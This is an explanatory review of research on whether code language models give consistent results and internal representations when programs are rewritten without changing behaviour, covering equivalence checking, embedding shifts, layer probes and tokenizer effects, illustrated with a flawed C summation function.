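# Are Code Language Models Invariant to Semantics-Preserving Program Transformations?

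## What does it mean for a code model to be invariant?

A code language model is a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of source code. Programmers use such models to write, explain and search code, and to look for bugs and security flaws. Most are text-based, meaning they receive a program as a sequence of small pieces of text.

A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, discards spacing, comments and the names of local variables, so two programs that look quite different can behave identically. A semantics-preserving transformation is a rewrite that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. A model is invariant to that transformation if it gives the same result for the original program and the rewritten one.

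Invariance matters most where a model judges code. Pei, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* that developers will stop trusting a bug detector whose result changes when two unrelated lines are swapped. A malware writer could also rewrite a program until a detector misses it.

### A function with a flaw, and five edits

This short function in the language C should add up the `n` elements of an array:

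```c
int sum(int *a, int n) {
    int total = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i <= n) {
        total += a[i];
        i++;
    }
    return total;
}
```

C numbers array elements from zero, so the last element of an array of length `n` is `a[n-1]`. The loop makes one pass too many and reads whatever lies in memory just after the array. Such an out-of-bounds read can crash a program or leak data.

Here are four rewrites that keep the function's behaviour, flaw included, and one edit that does not. Only the lines that change appear.

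```c
/* 1. rename total and i */
int acc = 0;  int k = 0;
while (k <= n) { acc += a[k]; k++; }
return acc;

/* 2. swap the two declarations */
int i = 0;
int total = 0;

/* 3. turn while into for */
for (; i <= n; i++) { total += a[i]; }

/* 4. move the addition into a helper function */
static int add(int t, int x) { return t + x; }
total = add(total, a[i]);

/* the repair */
while (i < n)
```

The rename edits the text in seven places without changing the program's behavior, while the repair removes the flaw by deleting one character.

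Each rewrite is safe only under certain conditions. Swapping the declarations works because neither uses the other's value. More generally, Wang and Christodorescu (2019) note in *COSET*, an early benchmark for neural models of code, that the order of independent statements is arbitrary and that variables can have any distinct names, because only the dependencies between them matter. They also distinguish rewrites that preserve behaviour from ones that only approximate it, such as replacing `int` with the wider `long`, which can change the result when the numbers are large.

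*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a precondition for each of its six rewrites. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop means moving the increment to the end of the loop body. If the body contains a `continue` statement, which jumps straight to the next pass, the new loop skips the increment and may never stop. Whether a rewrite preserves behavior also depends on the language. In Python, `x += e` and `x = x + e` agree for numbers, but for a list the first changes the existing list while the second builds a new one, so other parts of the program that use the original list may behave differently.

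*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) collects 94 transformations from 28 publications. The table shows a common transformation from each main family applied to `sum`.

| Family | Example on `sum` | Publications using it (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Names | rename `total` and `i` | 25 |
| Dead code | insert `if (0) { total = 7; }` | 12 |
| Control flow | turn `while` into `for` | 9 |
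| Data | write `a[i] + 0` for `a[i]` | 5 |
| Order | swap the two declarations | 5 |
| Comments | add a comment above the loop | 5 |
| Functions | create a helper for the addition | 3 |

Much of what researchers know about semantics-preserving transformations comes from studying renaming, and they have much less evidence about moving code between functions.

### Invariance, equivariance and discrimination

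Write x for a program, T for a transformation and f for the model, or for whichever part of it is under study. The model is invariant to T if

f(T(x)) = f(x)

for every program x to which T applies. If f returns a verdict, "vulnerable" or "safe", this is the right thing to ask for: `sum` deserves the same verdict under any names.

For other tasks it is the wrong thing to ask for. Suppose the question is which variable runs out of range. The correct answer for the original function is `i`, and after the rename it is `k`. The answer ought to change, in step with the program. This is equivariance:

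f(T(x)) = M(f(x))

where M is the change to the output that corresponds to T, here the replacement of `i` by `k`. Invariance is the special case in which M does nothing. Pei and colleagues use both properties inside a single model. Their simplest example is the fragment `x=2; y=4`, whose two statements can trade places. An equivariant model computes one vector per instruction, and when the instructions trade places the same vectors come out in the new order. A final step that ignores order, such as taking the average, then gives an invariant answer.

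A model that gives the same output for every input is perfectly invariant, so invariance alone doesn't make a model useful. For example, Hort and colleagues report that 54% of the functions in Devign, a widely used collection of 27,318 C and C++ functions labelled vulnerable or not, are labelled "non-vulnerable". A detector that always output "non-vulnerable" would therefore be right 54% of the time, and no rewrite of the code would change its output. The two trained detectors in their study, VulBERTa and PLBART, are right about 65% and 63% of the time.

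So a useful model also needs discrimination, the ability to give different results for programs that behave differently. This too is easy to achieve alone. A function that returns the program's text unchanged gives different results for any two different programs, but it isn't invariant to any transformation that changes the text. Achieving both is harder. For `sum`, the model must give the same result after the seven-place rename and a different result after the one-character repair.

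### What counts as the same behaviour

Under the usual strict definition, two programs are equivalent if they give identical outputs for all possible inputs. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) and *EquiBench* (2025), two benchmarks that ask language models whether pairs of programs are equivalent, both use this definition. Testing every input is infeasible even for small functions, since a function that takes an array of ten 32-bit integers has 2^320 possible inputs.

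No method can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. For equivalence, the argument starts with any program p and any input j. We can build a function t that first runs p on j and then returns the square of its own argument. If p stops on j, t computes squares; otherwise, t never returns. So t is equivalent to an ordinary squaring function exactly when p stops on j. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore always decide whether a program stops, which Alan Turing had already shown to be impossible.

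Rice's theorem implies that a computable function invariant to every semantics-preserving transformation must be constant. If such a function f gave different results for some programs, then "f returns this particular result" would be a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, and running f would decide it, which the theorem rules out. A real model accepts programs only up to some length, and a correct table of answers does exist for any finite set of programs, but no general procedure can fill in that table for every length. A meaningful claim of invariance therefore has to name the transformations it covers. He et al. claim invariance only to the family of operators they trained on.

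Researchers who rewrite programs to test models need a practical way to check that the rewrites preserve behaviour. Compilation is the weakest check. It catches broken syntax and mismatched types, but the flawed and repaired versions of `sum` both compile, even though they behave differently.

Tests are the most common way to check that a rewrite preserves a program's behavior. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rewrite short C++, Java and Python programs. They kept a rewrite only if it passed 100 tests and Claude Opus 4.5 agreed that it preserved the program's function, then inspected a fifth of the remaining rewrites by hand. Most studies take less care than this, but *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) shows how much care is needed.

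Dristi and Dwyer asked six language models to simplify or speed up Python code, then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs and rejected a rewrite if the two versions disagreed on any of them. Of 3,538 rewrites, 933 failed, with failure rates between 19% and 35% depending on the model. The benchmarks' own test suites had passed 202 of those 933. Having more tests did not obviously help, since the benchmark with about 21 tests per problem missed slightly more bad rewrites than the one with about eight. Generated inputs cannot cover everything either, so 933 is a lower bound on the number of rewrites that changed the code's behavior.

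Proof is the strongest check that a transformation preserves semantics. Horpácsi, Kőszegi and Horváth (2017), in *Trustworthy Refactoring via Decomposition and Schemes*, define a correct rewrite relative to a formal description of the programming language, in their case Erlang. They break a complicated rewrite into small steps and verify those. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because they prove particular rewrites correct and do not try to decide equivalence for arbitrary pairs of programs. Few studies of language models use proof, because someone must first write down the language's full semantics.

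Language models cannot be relied on to judge whether two programs are equivalent. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) tests whether models can write equivalence proofs that a program checks step by step. The models accepted 27 of 411 claims that an automatic solver had refuted.

Published tools contain errors of this kind. Hort and colleagues took 39 transformations from four of the 28 publications they had collected, ran them on Devign functions and read up to 20 results for each. They excluded 23 of the 39 because at least one result changed what the code does. This does not mean that most of the rewritten programs were wrong. But when a model changes its answer about "equivalent" code, the correct answer may occasionally have changed too.

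### Flawed code needs a second condition

The definition is hard to apply to code with a security flaw. The C standard gives no meaning to certain operations, and programmers call their behaviour undefined. *CC. Undefined Behavior*, a page from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, reproduces the standard's list. It includes moving a pointer just past the end of an array and then reading through it, and using an array subscript that is out of range. The last pass of the loop in `sum` does both, since `a[n]` is shorthand for that pointer operation.

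Undefined behavior can let a compiler change the whole function, not just return an unpredictable number. *Undefined behavior can result in time travel*, Chen's post on a Microsoft developer blog, describes a function with the same mistake, which searches a four-element table with the condition `i <= 4`. Each of the first four passes either returns true or continues. The fifth would be undefined, so a modern compiler may assume that it never happens. Under that assumption the function can only return true, so the compiler can replace all of it with `return true`, whether or not the value is in the table.

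When `n` is the length of the array, every call to `sum` ends in an undefined read, and the standard places no requirement on the result. Under a literal reading of the definition of equivalence, the repaired version therefore preserves the flawed version's behaviour on all those calls, as would a function that always returned 7. Input-output equivalence cannot distinguish a faithful rewrite from a repair in the cases that matter for security.

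Studies of vulnerable code therefore also require that the flaw survive the rewrite. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) tests CodeQL, a tool that traces untrusted data through a program. Its rewrites must preserve the function's interface and the vulnerable flow, which is the path the untrusted data takes. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents construct inputs that expose bugs, uses a looser condition. Its rewrites must keep the faulty behaviour and the path that triggers the bug, but they may change the program's other behaviour.

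The requirement is easy to break by accident. C loops over an array are usually written `for (i = 0; i < n; i++)`, so a person or a model that tidies `sum` into idiomatic form could repair it without noticing. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports a similar real case. A manual check of 63 rewrites found that 58 were fully equivalent and five changed how the code handles a missing value. In one compression library, a missing compressor name crashed the original program, but the rewritten program fell back on a default compressor. The researchers still counted these five as preserving, which is reasonable because the input that triggers the flaw they were studying never takes that path. In a dataset where the crash was the flaw, the same edit would repair the function but leave it labeled "vulnerable".

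### From text to vectors, and three ways to measure change

A text-based model first splits the program into tokens, which are often parts of words and need not match the units of the programming language. It looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for `<=` comes to depend on the `i` and the `total` around it. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state. A model that writes text turns the last token's final hidden state into probabilities for the next token, adds one token, and repeats. An embedding model condenses the hidden states into a single vector for the whole program, called an embedding, for example by averaging them. Training places the embeddings of related programs close together, which search tools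 rely on to find related code.

Rewriting a program can thus change a model's internal vectors, its answers, or both. Three measures recur in the literature.

The first is the embedding shift, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a program and its rewritten version. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Sun and colleagues multiply the shift by 100. An invariant model has a shift of zero, but any other value means little by itself.

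*CreativeBench* (2026) measures distances between programs with an embedding model called CodeXEmbed, on a scale that runs to 2. Solutions that different language models wrote to the same problems lie only 0.0813 apart on average, so a shift that is small relative to the full scale can still matter. Renaming one variable moves the embedding by 0.0008 and reformatting moves it by 0.0045, but lengthening a comment from 184 to 801 characters moves it by 0.0333, about two-fifths of the average distance between solutions.

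Scales also differ between models. For the heaviest control-flow rewrites, Sun and colleagues measured a shift (multiplied by 100) of 1.9 for OpenAI's older model Ada-002 and 7.3 for CodeR, a model built for code. But when the task was to find solutions to the same problem in other programming languages, CodeR had one among its top ten results 99.6% of the time, compared with 50.4% for Ada-002. Ada-002 may place all programs close together, in which case its small shifts are weak evidence that it recognises equivalent programs. The size of the shift is still informative, since the better retrievers in the study moved less on average. But it should be compared with another shift in the same model, ideally one caused by a real change of behaviour, such as the repair of `sum`.

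The flip rate is the share of rewritten inputs on which the model's answer, or the correctness of its answer, changes. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) uses the version based on correctness and counts only inputs that the rewrite actually altered. The two versions agree for yes-or-no questions with a fixed right answer. They can differ for open-ended tasks, where a model may replace one wrong answer with another. A flip rate based on answers needs no labels, so it can be used when the right answers are unknown. However, a detector that always answers "non-vulnerable" gets a perfect score. If the model chooses its words partly at random, some answers would also change without any rewrite. *TokDrift* avoids this by always taking the most probable next token.

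The oldest and simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the original programs minus accuracy on the rewritten ones. Li and colleagues point out that gains and losses cancel, and that programs the rewrite leaves unchanged dilute the result. Suppose a model judges 70 of 100 functions correctly, and a rewrite that applies to 40 of them turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. The accuracy drop is zero, even though the model's answer flipped on 20 of the 40 rewritten functions, a flip rate of 50%.

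Real detectors come close to this. Hort and colleagues applied the 16 transformations that passed their manual check to the Devign test set, and the predictions of VulBERTa and PLBART changed in 49% of cases. About 25% changed from "vulnerable" to "non-vulnerable" and 24% the other way, so the overall share of functions flagged as vulnerable hardly changed.

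## Do a model's internal representations change when the code is rewritten?

A model's internal representations change when the code is rewritten, in every model that researchers have measured. The size of the change depends on the kind of rewrite, the model and the layer. Turning one kind of loop into another changes a program's embedding only a little, while padding the program with dead code can change it a lot. In language models, the hidden states in the middle layers seem to change least.

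### Fourteen embedding models and 4,500 rewrites

Sun and colleagues measured the embedding shift in 14 models released between 2022 and 2025. Four specialise in code, such as UniXcoder, and ten handle general text, such as Ada-002. The researchers took 100 short functions in each of C++, Java and Python from HumanEval-X, a collection of programming problems with solutions in several languages. They rewrote each function in five ways and at three strengths, which gave 4,500 pairs of original and rewritten functions.

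A rewrite's strength is the share of the program's blocks, roughly its statements, that differ between the two versions. A light rewrite changes up to a third of the blocks, and a heavy one changes more than two-thirds. The shifts are again multiplied by 100. The averages below come from Sun and colleagues' figures for each model.

| Family | Light rewrites, average of 14 models | Heavy rewrites, average of 14 models | Heavy rewrites, lowest and highest model |
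|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow | 1.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 to 16.7 |
| Data and declarations | 1.5 | 8.6 | 3.0 to 24.3 |
| Formatting and renaming | 3.3 | 10.6 | 4.2 to 28.8 |
| Function boundaries | 2.8 | 13.5 | 4.7 to 37.1 |
| Dead code | 3.4 | 17.1 | 5.7 to 45.3 |

Control-flow rewrites moved the embeddings least in all 14 models and at all three strengths. Light renaming and reformatting moved them about two and a half times as far as light control-flow rewrites did, and in eight of the models moved them further than any other kind of light rewrite. Someone familiar with compilers might have expected renaming to matter least, since a compiler discards local names but has to work out that a `while` loop and a `for` loop do the same thing.

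Among heavy rewrites, dead code caused the largest shift in 13 of the 14 models. The largest of all was UniXcoder's, at 45.3, compared with 9.5 under light dead-code rewrites. The definition of strength helps explain the large shifts. The researchers count inserted statements as differences and divide by the length of the longer version, so a rewrite that only inserts dead code counts as heavy once the dead code makes up about two-thirds of the program. A function of seven statements would need at least 14 useless ones. If a model builds its embedding by averaging over all tokens, most of that average then comes from code that does nothing.

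Changes to function boundaries, such as moving a calculation into a helper, came second, although few studies of robustness include them.

The functions in this study are short, so a rewrite changes a larger share of each one than it would of a real source file. Sun and colleagues also made no edits that change behaviour, so their results show how far a behaviour-preserving rewrite moves an embedding, but not whether a bug fix would move it further.

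### Same function or same author

Sun and colleagues also ran two kinds of search, counting a search as successful if the ten nearest programs included a match. The first looked for the same function in other programming languages, using 3,712 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, with one solution each in C++, Java and Python. The second looked for other programs by the same person, using entries to Google's Code Jam competition by 50 prolific authors per language. Authors can be recognised by their naming, layout and favourite constructions, which semantics-preserving transformations alter.

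Models that did well at one search tended to do badly at the other. Across the 14 models, the correlation between the two success rates was −0.93.

| Model | Finds the same function | Finds the same author |
|---|---|---|
| CodeR | 99.6% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 32.3% |
| Doubao-Large | 86.5% | 60.1% |
| Ada-002 | 50.4% | 93.3% |
| E5-Base | 14.7% | 93.5% |
| Llama-Embed-8B | 14.2% | 97.3% |
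| UniXcoder | 12.6% | 88.8% |

If the 50 authors had contributed equally, ten programs picked at random would include one by the right author about 18% of the time, and Qwen3-8B does not score much higher. UniXcoder's 12.6% on the function search is far better than chance, because each query has only two correct answers among thousands of programs, but it is still poor for a model that specialises in code.

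The embeddings of models that search well by function still contain the author's habits. Sun and colleagues trained a small classifier on each model's embeddings to identify the author. They measured its accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of programs attributed to an author that are really theirs) and recall (the share of an author's programs that the classifier finds) and equals 1 when both are perfect. With CodeR's embeddings, the classifier's F1 was between 0.80 and 0.87, depending on the language, although style has less influence on which of CodeR's vectors lie close together. The tradeoff between algorithm labels and authorship was also weaker under such classifiers, with a correlation of −0.47.

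Model size seems to have a similar effect. As the Qwen3 embedding model grows from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, its success at finding the same function rises from 94.2% to 99.1%, while its success at finding the same author falls from 41.3% to 32.3%. But its average embedding shift over all families and strengths doesn't fall, and is 3.5 for the smallest version and 3.8 for the largest.

### Why a small shift can mislead

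Sun and colleagues conclude, from a comparison of averages, that models which search well by function also have representations that move less when code is rewritten. For changes to function boundaries, the representations of the five models that searched best moved by 5.5 on average, compared with 11.5 for the five that searched worst.

Some models don't fit those averages. E5-Base is among the five worst but moved by only 4.5, about half as far as CodeR, the best model, which moved by 9.2. Ada-002 is in neither group because its search results are middling, but it moved by 3.3, less than four of the five best.

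A fairer test uses all 14 models and averages each model's shifts over every family and strength. The rank correlation between shift and success at the function search is then about −0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The correlation disappears without UniXcoder and Llama-Embed-8B, which have the two largest shifts and the two worst search results.

The likely reason is how widely each model spreads its vectors. In many language models, all hidden states point in roughly the same direction, whatever the input. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured this on random pairs of solutions to programming problems. If the vectors were spread evenly, two unrelated programs would have a cosine similarity near 0. The averages ranged across layers from 0.74 to 0.97 in CodeLlama, 0.84 to 0.95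 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 to 0.98 in StarEncoder.

A little algebra shows what this does to the embedding shift. Suppose that every program's vector is the sum of a component m that all programs share and a deviation d of its own. Suppose also that all deviations are equally long, that they are at right angles to m, and that the deviations of unrelated programs are at right angles to each other. Then two unrelated programs have the cosine similarity

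ρ = |m|² / (|m|² + |d|²).

Now take a program and its rewritten version, and call the cosine similarity between their deviations c. The similarity of the full vectors is ρ + (1 − ρ)c, so

shift = (1 − ρ)(1 − c).

We care about the factor 1 − c, which measures how much the rewrite changed whatever distinguishes this program from others. The factor 1 − ρ depends only on the model and the layer. If a rewrite moves the deviation halfway to that of an unrelated program, c is 0.5. The shift is then 0.03 in a layer where ρ is 0.94 and 0.13 in a layer where ρ is 0.74. On the scale that Sun and colleagues use, these shifts are 3 and 13, even though the change is the same relative to the differences between programs.

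A fair comparison has to remove what all the programs' vectors have in common. Diera and colleagues first subtract the average vector of all programs from each program's vector. They then compute the average similarity between solutions to the same problem in different languages and subtract the average similarity between solutions to different problems in different languages. If a model places all programs close together, both averages are high and the difference is small. For rewrites, the equivalent would be the similarity between a program and its rewritten version, minus the similarity between two unrelated programs.

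Sun and colleagues don't report the similarity of random pairs for their 14 models, so readers can't apply this correction to their figures. E5-Base's small shifts are consistent with such crowding, but a model could also search badly for other reasons.

*ProjAgent* (Chen, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) describes a working system with the same problem. It uses a language model's hidden states to find functions in a repository that follow similar steps, but the similarity was uniformly high even for unrelated steps. Subtracting the average vector and then removing the single direction along which the vectors varied most made the similarities much more useful for distinguishing steps.

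Length is another source of error. In the data that Diera and colleagues used, an average solution has 279 characters in Python and 1,705 in Rust. Before any correction, pairs of languages with a larger difference in length had less similar representations, with a correlation between 0.24 and 0.49 depending on the model and layer. Diera and colleagues therefore kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters for their main comparisons. A heavy dead-code rewrite can triple the length of a program, so some of the shift in its representation may come from length alone. Inserting the same amount of code that does affect the result would help separate the effect of length from the effect of dead code.

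Comparisons within one model are safer, because the factor 1 − ρ cancels out. Heavy dead code shifts Ada-002's representations 3.3 times as much as heavy control-flow rewrites do, and UniXcoder's 2.7 times as much. Relative to control-flow rewrites, Ada-002 is therefore slightly more sensitive to dead code than UniXcoder, even though its raw shift under dead code is seven times smaller.

### The middle layers change least

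Rewriting code may affect some layers of a language model more than others. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, compared layers within Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They replaced the names of variables, parameters and fields in the HumanEval-X functions with random strings of two to seven characters, and kept only the functions that still passed their tests. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens and computed the cosine similarity between the averages for the original and renamed functions.

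The similarity was highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama's 32 and stayed high in layers 31 to 43 of Qwen's 64. The researchers repeated the comparison with functions that solve the same problem in different programming languages. These functions differ far more than renamed ones, since their keywords, types and grammar all differ, but the similarity was again at or near its peak in the same layers.

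Yin and colleagues also tested where the models represent syntax. They parsed each function into an abstract syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a program nest inside each other. Keeping the language model fixed, they then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a token's hidden state which type of tree node the token belongs to. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest point around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and then rose again towards the output. The layers that changed least under renaming were also the layers where the probe was least accurate.

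The rise near the output makes sense, because the next token has to be correct text in a particular language with particular names. If `total` in `sum` is renamed to `acc`, a model completing the function must write `return acc`, so its last layers need to be equivariant to the renaming. A yes-or-no judgement about the code should instead be invariant to it, but the model computes that judgement through the same final layers.

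Yin and colleagues compare raw cosine similarities without a baseline of random program pairs, so their peaks might only show that all programs have similar representations in the middle layers. But there are three reasons to think the peaks are real.

- In CodeLlama, a relative of one of the two models, Diera and colleagues found that unrelated programs were *least* similar in the middle layers. Crowding of that kind would produce a dip there.
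- The corrected measure of Diera and colleagues also gives its best separation between same-problem and random pairs at intermediate to late depth.
- The middle layers are good at telling programs apart, which uniformly similar vectors would not be.

Yin and colleagues tested whether hidden states can identify code clones, which are pieces of code that do the same thing. They declared two programs clones if the similarity of their hidden states exceeded a threshold chosen on separate validation data, and did no other training. On a benchmark built from a large collection of programming solutions, this method reached an F1 of 0.823 with Llama's best layer (layer 9) and about 0.86 with Qwen's (layer 38). Asking the models directly whether two programs were equivalent gave 0.684 for Llama and 0.768 for Qwen.

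So the middle layers of these models contain information about equivalence that their answers do not fully reflect. This information is also incomplete. A detector with precision and recall of 0.82 would miss 18% of clones, and 18% of the pairs it reported would not be clones.

Programs with the same function lie closer together in the middle layers, but their programming language can still be identified from their hidden states. Diera and colleagues trained probes to do this on their three models, and the probes were almost perfect at nearly every layer. Yin and colleagues' term for the middle layers, "language-agnostic", is therefore somewhat too strong.

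Yin and colleagues found small groups of neurons that matter mainly for one programming language. Switching off 315 of Llama's neurons (0.023%) cut its success rate at writing Go programs from 34.8% to 4.3%, but its Python success rate fell only from 46.3% to 44.5%. Invariance is partial in the sense that the representations of equivalent programs become more similar over the early layers, though never identical, and diverge again as the model prepares its output.

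### What a variable does, whatever its name

Distances between whole programs reveal little about which facts survive a rewrite. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied the roles of individual variables, using a list of eleven roles that the computer scientist Jorma Sajaniemi developed in the 2000s to study how people read code. In `sum`, `i` is a "stepper", which runs through predictable values, and `total` is a "gatherer", which accumulates values. Renaming either variable doesn't change its role.

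The researchers automatically labelled the roles of variables in about 127,000 source files and trained probes to recognise each role from the hidden states of five models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters. To make the task hard, they paired each variable that has a role with a similar-looking variable that lacks it. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes reached 0.91 in all five models.

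When Vasson and colleagues replaced the name of the variable in question with a neutral one in 100 pairs per role, AUROC fell by only 0.006 to 0.017, to about 0.88. A simple classifier that used only the variable's name dropped from 0.60 to 0.49 on the same pairs, so the renaming did remove the clue that names provide. But this test changed only one variable at a time and left all other names and comments alone. Yin and colleagues used a harsher test, renaming everything at once.

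Vasson and colleagues also made the opposite kind of edit, which removes a variable's role. For example, changing `total += a[i]` to `total = a[i]` makes `total` hold only the latest value instead of accumulating. After a language model checked the edits, 1,698 remained. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version 81% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only short character sequences in the code.

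The probes discriminate well in one sense, but with a threshold fixed in advance, each still classified the variable as having the role in 68% to 71% of the edited programs. The edit moves the hidden state in the right direction but not far enough to cross the threshold, because the rest of the program still looks like one in which the variable has that role. The one-character repair of `sum` would cause a similar problem, since it leaves almost everything that suggests the flawed version in place.

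Probe results also depend heavily on which token's hidden state is used. Language models of this kind process code from left to right, so in `total += a[i]` the hidden state at `total` is computed before the model processes the `+=`. In one of the layers tested, probes at the variable's own position ranked the original above the edited version only 50% to 59% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Probes at the end of the statement did so 79% to 92% of the time. A study that measured only the hidden state at the variable's name could wrongly conclude that the model does not detect the edit.

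A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain information, but not that the model uses it. When Vasson and colleagues changed the hidden states along directions associated with a role, the generated code often lost the role, but it usually failed its tests too. Working programs with a changed role were not clearly more common than when the hidden states were changed in random directions.

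### Is there an internal sense of correctness?

For bug detection, the most useful thing a model could represent is whether a program is correct. Some researchers have looked for a direction that represents this by averaging a model's hidden states over correct programs and subtracting the average over incorrect ones. The further a new program's hidden state lies along this direction, the more likely the program is to be correct. If a program's position along the direction depended only on its behaviour, a semantics-preserving transformation would not change it.

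Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested how far such a direction depends on surface differences. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two collections of Python tasks, HumanEval and the harder BigCodeBench. They made faulty programs by changing one small thing in a correct solution, such as a comparison operator, as in the two versions of `sum`, and kept those that failed the tests. A language model then rewrote each faulty program, for example by renaming variables, and they kept only the rewrites that failed in the same way as the faulty program.

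Ribeiro and colleagues computed a direction without the rewrites, and it separated correct from faulty programs with 83.3% accuracy on new BigCodeBench pairs and 71.6% on new HumanEval pairs. When they added the rewritten faulty programs, accuracy was 81.7% and 71.1%, respectively. They infer that the direction does not seem to depend on surface features.

The design only partly supports that, because the researchers rewrote the faulty programs but not the correct ones. This tests whether a flaw remains visible after a rewrite, which is what a vulnerability detector needs. It does not test whether a correct program still looks correct after a rewrite, so it would miss false alarms, which are the other way invariance can fail.

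The direction was also much less useful outside these controlled pairs. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to pick a correct solution from four that a language model had written independently, where guessing succeeds about a quarter of the time. The direction from single-fault BigCodeBench pairs succeeded 19.6% of the time on that benchmark, compared with 56.7% for one they computed from independently written correct and incorrect solutions. On HumanEval the gap was smaller, 47.6% against 52.8%. Adding the rewrites changed neither result by more than one percentage point.

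This suggests that "correctness" is not one fixed quantity inside the model. Telling a program from a slightly damaged copy of itself depends on different properties than telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one, so robustness to rewriting on the first problem is weak evidence of robustness on the second.

Changing the programming language is a more drastic test. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b to predict whether a program passes its tests. They used solutions in one language (Python, C++ or Java) for training, then applied the probes to separately generated solutions in another. The programs are not translations of each other, so this does not test semantics-preserving transformations, but it does test whether a model represents correctness independently of the language.

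When the language changed, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.79 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.86 to 0.69 for gpt-oss. The probability that the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the program was correct had about the same AUROC in every language, 0.76 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.69 for gpt-oss. The probes therefore lost much of their advantage over this simpler method on Qwen3-Coder and all of it on gpt-oss.

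Even the scores that held up after the change of language depended heavily on which problems the model tends to get wrong, not only on whether a particular solution was correct. When Campos and colleagues compared only solutions to the same problem, AUROC after the change of language was between 0.58 and 0.64 for every method. Knowing which problems the model tends to get wrong can help someone decide which programs to test first, but it can't distinguish the flawed `sum` from the repaired one, because both attempt the same problem.

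## Why do text-based models react to changes that do not affect the program?

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that stack the attention layers described earlier. A transformer's input is a program's tokens and their order, and every rewrite of `sum` changes at least one of the two. Renaming `total` and `i` replaces tokens, while swapping the two declarations changes only the order. Turning `while` into `for`, or moving the addition into a helper, changes both the tokens and their order. A compiler is designed to discard such differences, but a transformer has no step that does this, and its usual training task, predicting the next token, favors keeping them.

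### The tokenizer does not follow the grammar

A compiler also starts by splitting a program into tokens, but it follows the grammar of the language. It always splits the statement `total += a[i];` into seven tokens: `total`, `+=`, `a`, `[`, `i`, `]` and `;`. Extra spaces between them make no difference.

Most language models use byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens. As Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?*, the method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so common strings become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces.

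Tokens often cross grammatical boundaries. In one example from Li and colleagues, the code `+len(substring` becomes `+len`, `(sub` and `string`. One token joins an operator to a function name, and another joins a parenthesis to part of a variable name. If the programmer puts a space before each name, the tokens become `+`, ` len`, `(` and ` substring`, which is close to how a compiler would split the code.

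The space before a word matters because it is part of the token. *Say Anything but This* (2026) points out that vocabularies often list the same word twice, with and without a leading space, as separate entries with separate vectors. The model has to learn that the two entries mean the same thing.

### What one added space does

Li and colleagues designed *TokDrift* to measure how much this mismatch matters. They wrote 24 rewrite rules for Java and Python. Six change the style of names, such as `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`, and eighteen insert a space where the grammar allows one, such as `()` to `( )`. They applied one rule at a time to 1,546 programs and asked nine models to fix a bug in the program, translate it into the other language, or summarise it. Each model then had to rewrite the program from its own summary, so that they could use tests to score all three tasks.

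Adding a space can change how a program is tokenized and whether a model translates it correctly. In one example, the tokenizer split `.factorial` in the original program into `.factor` and `ial`, and the translation failed because it defined the factorial function as `comb` but later called it `combin`. With a space after the dot, the tokens were `.` and ` factorial`, and the translation was correct.

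Across the nine models, the average flip rate was 9.26% for the naming rules and 8.29% for the spacing rules. Average accuracy changed much less, from a loss of 2.90 points to a gain of 0.32 depending on the rule, because gains and losses cancelled out. Some models lost more accuracy than this. For example, adding a space after every operator cut the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on Java programs from 43.15% to 34.88%.

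The nine models came from three families in three sizes, and size helped only a little.

| Family (billions of parameters) | Rules | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (3, 8, 70) | Naming | 11.48% | 10.68% | 9.43% |
| | Spacing | 10.22% | 10.99% | 8.51% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5, 7, 32) | Naming | 7.73% | 7.95% | 8.27% |
| | Spacing | 7.07% | 8.87% | 5.71% |
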